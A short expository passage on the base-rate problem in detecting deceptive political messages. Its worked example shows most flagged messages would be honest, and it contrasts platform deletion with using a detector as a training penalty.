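Enforcement can still go wrong because deceptive messages may be rare and detectors make mistakes. Suppose 1% of a million political messages are deceptive, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 9,000 deceptive messages and 49,500 honest ones, so about 85% of the flagged messages are honest. A platform that deleted them all would suppress more legitimate speech than deception. If a developer uses the same detector as a penalty during training, its mistakes make the generator somewhat worse at arguing but don't delete anything a person wrote.
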